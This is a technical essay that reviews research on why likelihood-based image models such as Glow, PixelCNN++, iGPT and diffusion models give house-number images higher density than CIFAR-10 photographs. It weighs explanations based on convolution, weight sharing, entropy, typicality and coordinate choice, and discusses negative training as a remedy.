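Lu and colleagues compared PixelCNN++, an improved version of the convolutional PixelCNN, with iGPT, a transformer that predicts an image's pixels one after another. iGPT is the most useful of their models for testing whether convolution is the cause. Its attention layers can draw on any earlier pixel, near or far, so the architecture has no built-in preference for neighbouring pixels.

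They also included a diffusion model and two networks that were never meant to provide a density. I-JEPA and DINOv2 are transformers that turn an image $x$ into a list of features $f(x)$ for use in other tasks. Lu and colleagues gave them a score by extending the change-of-variables formula to maps that are not invertible:

$$\log \hat p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \sum_i \log \sigma_i(x)$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the nonzero singular values of the matrix of derivatives of $f$. They are the factors by which $f$ stretches small changes to the image in different directions. For a flow, the sum equals the usual log-determinant. For I-JEPA and DINOv2, the result may not integrate to one, so only the ranking is meaningful.

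Lu and colleagues measured simplicity without a neural network, using the size of the image's JPEG file and the average difference between adjacent pixels in a greyscale version. Positive correlations in the table mean that simpler images receive higher density.

| Model | Correlation with JPEG simplicity | Correlation with small pixel differences | Correlation with iGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
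| iGPT | 0.73 | 0.73 | |
| Diffusion model | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| I-JEPA | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 |

The scores from iGPT and PixelCNN++ have a correlation of 0.75, so if they are approximately Gaussian, the two models put roughly 78% of all pairs of photographs in the same order. iGPT, which has no convolution, therefore also ranks simple photographs above complex ones. This is hard to reconcile with the view that convolution creates the preference.

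Convolution could still make the preference stronger. The ranking from PixelCNN++, a convolutional network, follows JPEG simplicity more closely than the ranking from iGPT, a transformer (0.90 against 0.73). But the order reverses for differences between adjacent pixels, where iGPT has 0.73 and PixelCNN++ has 0.55. Those differences are the most local measure of all, whereas JPEG compresses blocks of 8 by 8 pixels.

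DINOv2 is an exception. Its ranking of CIFAR-10 images correlates at −0.05 with the diffusion model's, −0.07 with PixelCNN++'s and −0.02 with iGPT's, though at 0.42 with I-JEPA's. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the network's own inductive bias and to resolution, because DINOv2 learned from much larger pictures and they had to enlarge the CIFAR-10 images to fit it. Enlargement can't be the whole reason, since they enlarged the images for I-JEPA and the diffusion model too. On full-sized ImageNet photographs of eagles, however, the rankings of all three models, including DINOv2, correlate with one another at 0.54 to 0.57 and with JPEG simplicity at 0.51 to 0.66.

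All these correlations compare images within a single dataset. Lu and colleagues show densities for house numbers only from Glow, so they don't report an AUROC for iGPT on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. A model that gives simple photographs higher density than complex ones will probably give house numbers high density too, but it could have learned enough about photographs to lower the density of everything else.

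### Training on the most complicated images

The models may favour simple images because their training sets contain many of them. To test this, Lu and colleagues trained new models on only the 10% of CIFAR-10 training images with the lowest density, which are the busiest and most textured. They then trained models on only the single lowest-density image, which was the same one out of 50,000 for the base versions of iGPT, PixelCNN++ and Glow.

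The table shows the correlation between each new model's ranking of the test images and the ranking by the same model trained on the full dataset. Where there are two figures, they come from points far apart in training.

| Training images | PixelCNN++ | iGPT | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| Lowest-density 10% | 0.91, 0.98 | 0.80, 0.94 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| One image | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.96, 0.94 | 0.89, 0.84 |

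Models trained only on complicated images give their highest densities to simple ones, so resemblance to a large part of the training set can't explain why simple images get high density.

In the first row, neither PixelCNN++ nor iGPT shows a preference for simple images before training, so both have to learn it. Untrained Glow already shows it to some degree, and Lu and colleagues infer that Glow's architecture favours simple images. Convolution alone cannot explain this, because PixelCNN++ is also convolutional and starts at 0.02. The difference more likely comes from how a flow computes density from pixel values.

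PixelCNN++ is also the only model that loses the usual ranking after training on a single image, the most extreme of Lu and colleagues' experiments. They report that it ranks the test images partly by their similarity to the training image, and they suspect that a convolutional autoregressive model overfits to that image's colours and textures. The transformer keeps the preference for simplicity even with this training.

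### Why complicated training images lead to the same ranking

These results look less mysterious in a model so small that one can work it out by hand. Let the model predict that each pixel value equals the previous one, with errors that follow a Laplace distribution, a sharp peak with exponential tails. Its width $b$ is the only parameter. Ignoring the first pixel, the log density of an image with $D$ values is

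$$\log p(x) = -\frac{1}{b}\sum_i |x_i - x_{i-1}| \;-\; D\log 2b$$

Maximum likelihood sets $b$ to the average difference between successive values in the training images. But changing $b$ can't change which of two images has the higher density, because the second term is the same for both and the first always favours the smoother image. So the model ranks images the same way whether it is trained on photographs, house numbers or one very complicated picture.

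Suppose that successive values differ by 10 grey levels on average in photographs and by 4 in house numbers (both figures are invented). Trained on photographs, the model needs 5.8 bits per dimension for photographs and 4.9 for house numbers. Trained on house numbers, it needs 6.6 for photographs and 4.4 for house numbers. Each dataset gets higher density from the model trained on it, but both models give house numbers higher density than photographs. Low density therefore identifies photographs as out-of-distribution for the model trained on house numbers, but fails to identify house numbers for the model trained on photographs. The real Glow models show the same pattern.

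A real network adapts its predictions to the context, so its ranking can depend on the training set, as it does in the 0.13 result for PixelCNN++. But the small model shows that a network can produce these rankings without any special preference for simplicity. It only needs to learn that neighbouring values are similar, which it can do even from very busy photographs.

However, the small model has both of convolution's assumptions built in. It uses only a neighbouring pixel and applies the same rule everywhere. iGPT drops the first assumption but keeps most of the second, since a transformer uses the same weights at every position and learns to distinguish positions through an extra input. Like a convolutional network, it can therefore learn how neighbouring pixels relate from every position in a single picture. By contrast, the fully connected Glow of Schirrmeister and colleagues shares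 no weights between positions.

Weight sharing could reconcile the two sets of results. Networks with shared weights, whether convolutional or not, quickly learn that neighbouring pixels are alike, and the fully connected Glow, the only network here without shared weights, is the one that ranked clothing above digits. If so, convolution hurts detection more by reusing weights than by using a small window. But the comparison is loose, because the fully connected Glow also differs from iGPT in nearly every other respect.

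### Diffusion transformers, transformer flows and a different kind of attention

The Diffusion Transformer failed on close-up photographs of textures, which are unlike the ImageNet pictures it was trained on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* also reports a result that may explain the failure: when noise is added to the textures, the network often reconstructs them accurately, despite having trained only on ImageNet. The diffusion loss measures reconstruction error, so an accurate reconstruction counts as high density. The network has evidently learned to remove noise from surfaces in general, as one would expect of a model that relies on local features.

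This is the clearest failure of a transformer outside its training distribution. However, the Diffusion Transformer works on a compressed version of the picture rather than on pixels. A separate convolutional network produces that version, so convolution still affects the transformer's input.

*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) compares density models of pixels with density models of features. A diffusion model of CIFAR-10's pixels also fails on house numbers in this paper, but a density fitted to the output of the second-to-last layer of ResNet18, a convolutional classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 labels, separates the two datasets better. So a convolutional network can retain the information needed for detection when its training objective rewards doing so, although this classifier had labels to learn from and the pixel models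 did not.

A transformer flow would be the best model for a direct test, because it uses attention and computes an exact density. The leading candidate is TarFlow (Zhai et al., 2025), but work on it has concentrated on generating images. For example, *Generalizing Score-based generative models for Heavy-tailed Distributions* (2026) builds a version at least ten times smaller than the original and evaluates whether it can serve as one component of a larger sampling method. It does not examine the density the model assigns to images from outside its training distribution.

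One flow with "attention" does have excellent detection results, but the word means something else there. Kumar, Hanfeld and colleagues (2021), in *InFlow*, report an AUROC of 100% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Their coupling layers multiply the outputs of the shift and scale networks by a number $c(x)$ that is either 0 or 1:

$$y_{\text{change}} = x_{\text{change}}\odot\exp\big(s(x_{\text{id}})\,c(x)\big) + t(x_{\text{id}})\,c(x)$$

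When $c$ is 1, this is an ordinary coupling layer. When $c$ is 0, the layer leaves its input unchanged, and so does the whole flow. The image's density is then the Gaussian density of its pixel values, and the volume term is zero. For images with $c = 1$, the volume term is never negative, because the scale networks can't output negative numbers, so these images get much higher density.

The result therefore depends entirely on how the model chooses $c$. Kumar and colleagues choose it with a statistical test of whether two batches of images come from the same distribution. A convolutional encoder reduces each image to 32 features, and the test compares 50 new images with 250 familiar ones. If randomly regrouping the images would rarely produce a difference as large as the observed one, all 50 new images get $c = 0$. The flow itself uses ordinary 3 by 3 convolutions.

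The test therefore labels images as out-of-distribution before the flow assigns them a density. It also uses 50 images at a time, while the other AUROCs in this debate come from scoring each image alone. The flow fails when the test fails, as on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, many of which show the same kinds of object as CIFAR-10. InFlow's AUROC there is only 55.6%. InFlow is evidence that batches of images are easier to tell apart than single images, but it is irrelevant to what a transformer's attention would do.

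### Where does locality come from?

If transformers also learn to rely on neighbouring pixels, that preference must come from the images. Lukoianov and colleagues argue that this is where diffusion models get it, and the linear denoiser already described is only part of their evidence. They also measured how strongly each of a network's output pixels responds to a change in each input pixel, and call the resulting map the sensitivity field. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional U-Net and a diffusion transformer have similar fields, even though attention lets the transformer use the whole image from the first layer. Both fields resemble that of the best linear denoiser.

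The linear denoiser even explains why that area shrinks as the noise fades, which Kamb and Ganguli had to calibrate by hand. It breaks the noisy image into principal components, patterns of pixels that vary independently across the dataset, and multiplies each by

$$\frac{\lambda_i^2}{\lambda_i^2+\sigma^2}$$

where $\lambda_i^2$ is the variance of the component in the data and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. With heavy noise, only the components with the largest variance survive, and in photographs these are broad, smooth patterns. Each output pixel then depends on a wide area. As the noise goes to zero, all the factors approach one, the denoiser returns its input, and each output pixel depends only on itself.

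Lukoianov and colleagues also tested whether changing the training images would change the network's behaviour. They added a faint letter W in a random colour to the same place in every CIFAR-10 image, so that the pixels of the W were correlated with one another across the picture. When they trained the U-Net from scratch on these images, its sensitivity fields became W-shaped at low noise. On CelebA-HQ, a set of aligned faces, the fields also depend on position, and an output pixel near one eye responds to other parts of the face. A convolutional network can evidently learn long-distance relations when the data contain them, so the architecture doesn't force the network to behave locally on CIFAR-10.

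They then compared formulas for predicting what a trained U-Net generates from given noise. The table shows how much of the variance in the network's outputs each formula explains.

| Prediction | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula of Kamb and Ganguli | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Linear denoiser | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Formula of Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
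| Second U-Net with different starting weights | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Lukoianov and colleagues' own formula replaces Kamb and Ganguli's square patches with regions computed from the dataset's pixel correlations. It also drops translation equivariance, because including it did not improve the formula. The low figures for Kamb and Ganguli's formula are puzzling, since Kamb and Ganguli themselves measured about 90%, though on other networks and with other settings. Even the best formula leaves 41% of the variance on CIFAR-10 unexplained, while a second network leaves 15%, so the networks must learn more than correlations between pairs of pixels. In their revised abstract, Lukoianov and colleagues grant that architecture influences image quality, but maintain that its main role is to capture the locality already present in the data.

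They did not measure density, but their argument extends to it in one simple case. The linear denoiser is the optimal one for a Gaussian distribution with the covariance of the dataset, and that Gaussian has a density:

$$\log p(x) = -\frac12\sum_i \frac{a_i^2}{\lambda_i^2} + \text{constant}$$

Here $a_i$ is the amount of component $i$ in the image, measured from the average image. Fine detail belongs to components with small variance, so it lowers the density a lot, and smooth images get high density. The Gaussian has no layers and uses no information about which pixels are neighbours, so rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way would leave all its densities unchanged.

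Such a Gaussian can explain only part of the effect, because it has the same limit as a constant-volume flow. Even an image with no detail gains only 0.72 bits per dimension over the training images, which is less than house numbers gain under Glow. To produce the larger gap, a model must estimate from the context where its predictions will be accurate. This requires something more flexible than a covariance matrix, but not necessarily a convolution.

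### How much is left for convolution

iGPT's ranking of CIFAR-10 shows that a model can favour simple images without convolution, and the Diffusion Transformer's failure on textures suggests the same. But image statistics alone don't seem to explain the preference either, because the fully connected Glow ranked clothing and digits differently from the convolutional one, even though both learned from the same pictures.

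The images and convolution probably both contribute. Neighbouring pixels in images tend to be alike, and convolution makes this regularity easier to learn. A fully connected network has to learn it separately at each position, and at 4.8 bits per dimension it had learned little of it. If this explanation is right, a fully connected flow with enough data and training to match the convolutional model's fit should also begin to give digits higher density, unless what it learns about position outweighs this effect. This would not follow from the other explanations. The evidence so far doesn't show whether the fully connected network avoids the bias or has merely failed to learn the regularity.

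To test whether convolution is the cause, one would have to train two models on CIFAR-10 that differ only in whether they use convolution or attention to make predictions. Both would need the same masks or pixel order and the same density on held-out photographs, and both would then score the house numbers in SVHN. A third model without shared weights would separate the effect of weight sharing from that of locality. Retraining all three on CIFAR-10 with its pixels rearranged would be a further check, because the rearrangement removes the benefit of convolution but preserves the statistical relations between pixels. No published comparison described here controls for all of this. A smaller test would still be useful. Lu and colleagues already had a trained iGPT and a trained PixelCNN++, and would only have needed to score SVHN with both.

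## Could the high density be correct?

Even a perfect model of photographs might give house numbers high density. Explanations based on convolution, weight sharing or coupling layers assume instead that the network's density estimates are wrong. If the estimates are correct, the problem lies in the data or in using density to detect unfamiliar images, and no change of architecture would fix it. Researchers have based arguments for this possibility on the variance of pixel values, the geometry of high-dimensional distributions, entropy, and the way density depends on coordinates.

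### A narrow distribution inside a broad one

Nalisnick and colleagues derived their variance explanation from a quadratic approximation. Let $P$ be the distribution of the photographs, $Q$ that of the house numbers, and $p$ the model's density. Close to an image $x_0$,

$$\log p(x)\approx\log p(x_0)+g^\top(x-x_0)+\tfrac12\,(x-x_0)^\top A\,(x-x_0)$$

where $g$ is the slope of the log density at $x_0$ and the matrix $A$ is its curvature. If $x_0$ is the average image of both datasets, the slope term averages to zero, and only the covariance matrices $\Sigma_P$ and $\Sigma_Q$ matter:

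$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p]-\mathbb{E}_P[\log p]\approx\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\big(A\,(\Sigma_Q-\Sigma_P)\big)$$

Around a peak the curvature is negative, so the dataset that varies less gets the higher average density. For the constant-volume Glow, this reduces to comparing the variances in each colour channel, which favours SVHN whatever the network's weights are. Replacing the Gaussian latent distribution with a Laplace or logistic one would not change this.

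Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. ImageNet varies more than either, which is consistent with the high density that a Glow trained on ImageNet assigns to both. If this fully explains the high density, then the density is correct, because a broad distribution has high density near its centre.

The assumption of equal averages is rough, though. The two average images differ by up to 38 grey levels, and a difference of about 27 is enough to cancel SVHN's advantage at an average pixel value. The predicted effect also looks too small. Suppose both datasets were round Gaussians with the same centre and variances of 0.0626 and 0.0502 per pixel value, close to the real ones. A perfect model of the broader Gaussian would then favour the narrower one by $\tfrac12(1-0.0502/0.0626)$, which is 0.099 nats, or 0.14 bits per dimension. Glow's actual gap is 1.075 bits per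 dimension.

Lu and colleagues tested the explanation by adding faint Gaussian noise to the SVHN images. The noisy images received lower density than the CIFAR-10 images, even though their pixel variance had risen only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still far below CIFAR-10's 0.06262. Lu and colleagues give the variance of the noise as 0.0064, but that would have raised the total to about 0.0566. Their figures make sense if 0.0064 is the standard deviation, which corresponds to a variance of 0.00004. A standard deviation of 0.0064 is about 1.6 grey levels, which is hard to see.

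They infer that a quadratic approximation is too coarse for real images. But Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, fitted a multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10. Its log density is exactly quadratic, and its AUROC against SVHN is 2%, even worse than the 16% of PixelCNN++. This suggests a narrower conclusion, since a quadratic can produce the inverted ranking if it keeps the correlations between pixels.

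Correlations also explain why so little noise matters. A pattern of fine detail has very little variance in photographs, say 0.00002. Noise that adds 0.00004 to that variance lowers the Gaussian's log density by one nat on average, although 0.00004 is less than a thousandth of the variance of a single pixel. The noise test therefore rules out an explanation based on the variance of separate pixels, but not one based on the full covariance. The covariance explanation is largely about smoothness. Since a Gaussian fits photographs badly, its high density for house numbers is no evidence of what the correct density would be.

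### High density without samples

A distribution's most probable outcome may almost never occur. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. In 100 tosses, the most probable single sequence is 100 heads, with a probability of $3.2\times10^{-13}$. Any particular sequence of 75 heads and 25 tails is about 850 billion times less probable. But there are $2.4\times10^{23}$ such sequences and only one with 100 heads, so the number of heads falls between 65 and 85 about 98% of the time.

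The sequences with roughly 75 heads make up the typical set. In general, the typical set contains every $x$ whose log density is close to the average for the distribution:

$$\big|-\log p(x)-H[p]\,\big|\le\epsilon$$

Here $H[p]$ is the entropy, the average of $-\log p(x)$, and $\epsilon$ is a chosen tolerance. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions behaves like the coin. Its log density is highest at the origin, about 1,536 nats above that of an average sample, but almost all its samples lie about 55 units from the origin.

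House numbers could be like the sequence of 100 heads. Their high density would then be correct, even though the distribution of photographs would almost never produce one. This would explain why models trained on CIFAR-10 don't generate house numbers. It would also mean that a detector should check whether an image's density is typical rather than whether it is high.

Wang and colleagues constructed a case in which outliers have high density under the true distribution. They trained a VAE on CIFAR-10 and treated it as the true distribution because they could at least bound its density. To make outliers, they set half of its latent values to zero, where the prior density peaks. These outliers had higher density under the VAE than its ordinary samples did.

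They then trained a PixelCNN++ and an energy-based model, which gives each image an unnormalized density, on 80,000 samples from the VAE. Both models correctly gave the outliers higher density, but the energy-based model was less accurate because it separated the two groups much less than the VAE did. Some energy-based models rank house numbers below photographs, which seems to help detection but could also reflect an inaccurate density. This experiment doesn't settle that case, because its outliers lie inside the support of the true distribution by construction.

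Zhang and colleagues object that the typical-set argument requires house numbers to lie within the support of the photographs, since their true density would otherwise be zero. If the supports overlap, no detector can be perfect, because some images could have come from either source. But this unavoidable error can be tiny. For example, a detector that rejects only a result of 100 heads always catches a two-headed coin and wrongly rejects the biased coin with probability $3.2\times10^{-13}$.

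They also show that with overlapping supports, a wrong model can detect outliers better than the true distribution. Neyman and Pearson proved that the best score for telling $P$ from a known $Q$ is the ratio of their densities. A model whose density is proportional to that ratio is wrong about $P$ but detects samples from $Q$ better than the true density does. To demonstrate this, they treated a published Glow model as the true distribution and briefly trained a smaller Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The smaller model fit fresh samples worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45 for the true model, but it detected CelebA faces better, with an AUROC of 98% against 96%.

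*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives a one-dimensional version, with familiar data from a Gaussian centred on 0 and outside data from one centred on 2. Scoring by the true density gives an AUROC of about 86%. As a model's centre moves towards minus infinity, it fits the familiar data worse, but its AUROC approaches 92%, the best achievable. Zhang and colleagues regard such results as a reason to doubt that the supports of real datasets overlap. But nothing about the two Gaussians is implausible, and they suggest a different reading, which is that density is not the best score for this task even when it is exactly right.

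The objection that the typical set is arbitrary is harder to answer. Replacing one sequence with 75 heads in the coin's typical set with the sequence of 100 heads gives a set that is the same size and slightly more probable, so it could define what is normal equally well. The typical set differs only in that its members are almost equally probable, and Zhang and colleagues see no reason why detection should require that.

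Whether a point is typical also depends on what is measured. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* notes that the origin of a high-dimensional Gaussian is highly atypical in its length but typical in the average of its coordinates. The vector of all ones has exactly the typical length, but its average is about 55 standard deviations too high. The same problem arises when a Glow trained on photographs is given images of house numbers. Their total density is far from typical, but Osada and colleagues found that their latent vectors have the typical length, so a test of latent typicality accepts them.

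Zhang and colleagues prefer to assume that the supports are disjoint, because nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution even with unlimited samples. Under this assumption, which they concede is untestable, the high density is a modelling error. The absence of house numbers among a model's samples doesn't rule out this error, because their small-volume example shows that a model can make it and still almost never generate an image from outside the distribution.

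### Entropy and the cost of unfamiliarity

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem make the case for the data with an identity that holds for any model. Adding and subtracting the true log density splits the average log density of each dataset into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p]=-H(P)-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p),\qquad \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p]=-H(Q)-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)$$

The entropy is what an ideal compressor built for that dataset would need, and the divergence is the extra cost of using this model instead. Subtracting gives

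$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p]-\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p]=H(Q)-H(P)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p)$$

Detection by density fails on average when this difference is negative. That can happen even if the model fits the photographs perfectly ($\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p)=0$), provided the entropy of photographs is sufficiently higher than that of house numbers. The identity also explains why the effect runs in one direction, since swapping the datasets reverses the sign of the entropy difference.

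A higher average density doesn't guarantee that most house numbers have a higher density than most photographs. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to bound how often a random house number has a higher density than a random photograph. If the difference between their densities has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, with $\mu$ positive, the probability is at least $1-\sigma^2/\mu^2$. For a mean difference of three standard deviations, the bound is 89%. The bound is loose, however. Glow's AUROC of 8.8% means that the house number has the higher density about 91% of the time. If the densities are roughly Gaussian, this corresponds to a mean difference of about 1.35 standard deviations, for which the inequality guarantees only 45%.

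Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the separate terms, because entropy is difficult to estimate in high dimensions, but published scores put limits on them. No model can encode a dataset in fewer bits on average than its entropy, so the best available score is an upper limit on the entropy. This limit is 2.37 bits per dimension for photographs, from the cascaded diffusion model, and 2.057 for house numbers, from a Glow trained on SVHN. The table applies these limits to the Glow trained on CIFAR-10, in bits per dimension.

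| | Photographs | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost under the CIFAR-10 Glow | 3.464 | 2.389 |
| Entropy | at most 2.37 | at most 2.057 |
| Divergence from the model | at least 1.09 | at least 0.33 |

Glow's poor fit to its own photographs adds at least 1.09 bits, slightly more than the entire gap of 1.075. The identity therefore doesn't show that entropy inverts Glow's ranking. If a model encoded photographs in 2.37 bits while house numbers stayed at 2.389, the order would be right by about 0.02 bits. But improvements tend to help both datasets. Compared with Glow, the full PixelCNN of Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh uses about 0.34 fewer bits on photographs and 0.26 fewer on house numbers. Scoring SVHN with a diffusion model that compresses CIFAR-10 to 2.37 bits would help test whether a better fit corrects the order.

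The best direct evidence for a role of entropy comes from noise. Kim and Yoon prove a lower bound for what happens when Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ turns the house numbers $Q$ into a noisy version $Q'$:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p]-\mathbb{E}_{Q'}[\log p]\;\ge\;\frac D2\log\!\big(e^{2H(Q)/D}+2\pi e\sigma^2\big)-H(P)-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p)$$

The last two terms add up to the measured negative log-likelihood of photographs, which is 3.464 bits per dimension for the Glow of Nalisnick and colleagues. The entropy of the noise alone exceeds this once $\sigma$ passes about 2.7 grey levels, or 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1. Above that level, the photographs must have the higher average density, whatever the network has learned. In Kim and Yoon's experiments, the AUROC approached 100% at about the same noise level, assuming that they used the 0-to-1 scale and that their Glow fits about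 as well.

Lu and colleagues saw the reversal at 0.0064, where the noise accounts for only 2.8 of the 3.464 bits. The rest must come from the entropy of the house numbers themselves and from a larger divergence, because noisy images don't follow the smoothness patterns the model has learned.

Low entropy is not sufficient for high density. A dataset that consists of one image of random noise, repeated forever, has no entropy at all, but Glow would need nearly 16 bits per dimension for it. House numbers get high density because their entropy is low and the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)$ is also small. Local features can explain the second condition. Suppose the model predicts each pixel value $x_i$ only from a set of nearby earlier values $N_i$. The divergence then splits exactly into two sums:

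$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)=\sum_i\Big[H_Q(x_i\mid N_i)-H_Q(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Big]+\sum_i\mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(x_i\mid N_i)\,\|\,p(x_i\mid N_i)\big)\Big]$$

The left-hand sum is the extra code length from ignoring distant pixels when encoding house numbers, which is small if each pixel's neighbours already predict it well. The right-hand sum is the extra code length from having learned the local rules from photographs, which is small if the same rules hold in both datasets. Showing a digit instead of a dog can increase either sum only through the image's local statistics.

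This connects the entropy explanation to the one based on inductive bias. The entropies determine which dataset can get the higher average log-likelihood, and shared local features keep the penalty for unfamiliar images too small to prevent it. The two views of correctness also differ over this penalty. It should be infinite if the datasets have disjoint supports, but Glow's penalty for house numbers is at most 2.389 bits per dimension, since that is its entire average negative log-likelihood on those images.

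### Different coordinates, different densities

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that density would be an unreliable score even if a model had learned it perfectly. They start from the principle that, with unlimited data, whether something counts as an anomaly should not depend on which of two equivalent formats describes it. Density violates this principle, while an ideal classifier satisfies it, because translating every picture into another lossless format doesn't change which ones show dogs.

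Suppose we scale pixel values from 0 to 1 and store the square of each value instead of the value itself. The pictures are the same, but by the change-of-variables formula, the density at a pixel value $v$ is divided by $2v$. The log-density of an image whose values are all 0.1 rises by 2.3 bits per dimension, and that of an image whose values are all 0.9 falls by 0.85. This shifts the difference between them by nearly three times the gap between house numbers and photographs. Le Lan and Dinh point out that cameras and image-processing software already apply transformations that nobody chose with anomaly detection in mind.

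They prove that coordinates can produce any ranking whatever. Let $p^*$ be the true density, positive everywhere, and let $s(x)$ be any continuous score that stays above some positive number. Leave every coordinate of the image unchanged except the last, and replace that one with

$$z_D=\int_0^{x_D}\frac{p^*(x_{<D},t)}{s(x_{<D},t)}\,dt$$

The derivative of $z_D$ with respect to $x_D$ is $p^*(x)/s(x)$, so dividing the old density by this factor gives $s(x)$. A constant score makes all images equally dense, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can tell any of them apart. Fixing the overall shape of the distribution doesn't help, because in two or more dimensions a continuous invertible map can swap the densities of one normal point and one outlier while leaving a standard Gaussian distribution unchanged.

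They also give an example with ordinary colours. Nearly all pixels in a picture are shades of black within a range of 10 levels per channel. About one in a thousand is white, within a range of 1 level, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. (The paper prints the share of white as $1001^{-3}$, but its densities require $1/1001$.) A person would call the white pixels anomalous, but they have the same density as the black ones because their small probability is spread over a proportionally small volume. Only the dark grey pixels have a lower density.

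Zhang and colleagues reply that a change of coordinates cannot move an image into the support, because it multiplies the density by a positive number, which leaves a density of zero at zero. If house numbers lie outside the support, they have the lowest true density in every coordinate system. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the photographs makes their density positive everywhere, so the assumption of strictly disjoint supports is fragile.

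With that answer, the theorem still holds, but house numbers don't get a high density. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 2 grey levels, and a house number differs from the nearest photograph by 30 levels at every pixel value (both figures are invented). Its log-density is then lower than the photograph's by $\tfrac12\times3{,}072\times(30/2)^2$, or about 346,000 nats. Only an extreme change of coordinates could reverse this ranking.

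PixelCNN provides a further reason to doubt that coordinates cause the observed failure. It assigns probabilities to images made of whole numbers, and relabelling the 256 possible values doesn't change those probabilities, yet it also assigns higher probabilities to house numbers. Le Lan and Dinh accept that their construction doesn't carry over directly to discrete data, but note that the choice of how finely to divide the values is also arbitrary. Their argument shows that density has no built-in connection to abnormality, but it doesn't explain why networks trained on ordinary pixel values all assign overly high likelihoods to smooth images.

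### No score works against every alternative

A different score would also have blind spots. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any score a detector computes from a single image, some other distribution $Q$ produces exactly the same distribution of scores as $P$, so the AUROC is 50%. This holds even if the score is based on perfect knowledge of $P$. The only condition is that different images can share a score.

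The proof groups all images with the same score, then shifts probability between images within each group while keeping the group's total the same. With the biased coin, $Q$ could produce the same number of heads as before but always put the heads first. Its sequences would then be as probable under $P$ as those the coin really produces. Detectors based on probability or typicality would both miss this change, because they use the same number. Counting the switches between heads and tails would easily reveal this $Q$, but that test would miss other distributions.

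The theorem rules out a universal detector, but a detector could still work on house numbers. The theorem also covers some distributions nobody would want to flag, such as a subset of ordinary photographs. In practice, a claim about detection therefore means little until someone specifies which outside images matter.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reaches a similar position from Bayes' rule. If $q$ is the density of the outside images, the odds that an image $x$ came from outside are

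$$\frac{P(\text{outside}\mid x)}{P(\text{inside}\mid x)}=\frac{q(x)}{p^*(x)}\times\frac{P(\text{outside})}{P(\text{inside})}$$

A density model estimates only $p^*(x)$, which isn't enough to determine the odds. The paper gives the example of a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that has learned how common each breed is will rate any dog as 100 times more suspicious than any cat, because each breed of dog is that much rarer. The model's density is correct for the breeds, but it doesn't help detect animals other than cats and dogs.

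Ranking images by density alone gives the same order as the odds only if $q(x)$ is the same for every image. Le Lan and Dinh trace this reading to Bishop's 1994 paper, which interpreted a density threshold as a comparison with a uniform background. For images, a uniform background means that every pixel value is equally likely and independent of the others, which is random noise. A density threshold is therefore the ideal test for telling photographs from noise, and Glow rejects noise by a wide margin. Images of house numbers don't resemble noise, so there is no particular reason to expect the same test to reject them.

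## Which training choices push density down outside the training distribution?

No detector works against every kind of outside image, but developers can choose the kinds that matter and put examples of them into training. Negative training does this most directly, by raising the density of one dataset while lowering that of another. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP to maximize

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}}\log p_\theta(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{\substack{x\in\mathcal{O}\\ \log p_\theta(x)>c}}\log p_\theta(x)$$

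Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the training set of $N$ images, $\mathcal{O}$ is the outside dataset, and $M$ is the number of outside images whose log density is above a cutoff $c$. The left-hand sum is ordinary maximum likelihood. The right-hand sum lowers the log density of each outside image until it reaches $c$. Without a cutoff, the model could improve the objective indefinitely by moving the density of outside images closer to zero, and the right-hand sum would dominate the left. For colour images, Kirichenko and colleagues set $c$ to −100,000 nats, or about 47 bits per dimension, which is three times the figure for random noise under the Glow model of Nalisnick and colleagues.

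The experiments paired CIFAR-10 with SVHN, CIFAR-10 with CelebA, and Fashion-MNIST with MNIST, with training in both directions for each pair. The densities of the two datasets separated clearly every time.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with PixelCNN++ on clothing and digits. Across five training runs, the AUROC rose from 9.7% under maximum likelihood to 100.0%, while the average log density of held-out clothing fell by 12 nats, from −1,550 to −1,562, or about 0.02 bits per dimension.

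RealNVP and PixelCNN++ can therefore represent a density that ranks these datasets correctly, and gradient descent learns such a density when the objective includes the out-of-distribution images. Both networks are convolutional, so convolution doesn't prevent a model from ranking clothing above digits or photographs above house numbers. At most, it influences which ranking the model learns when the objective doesn't specify one.

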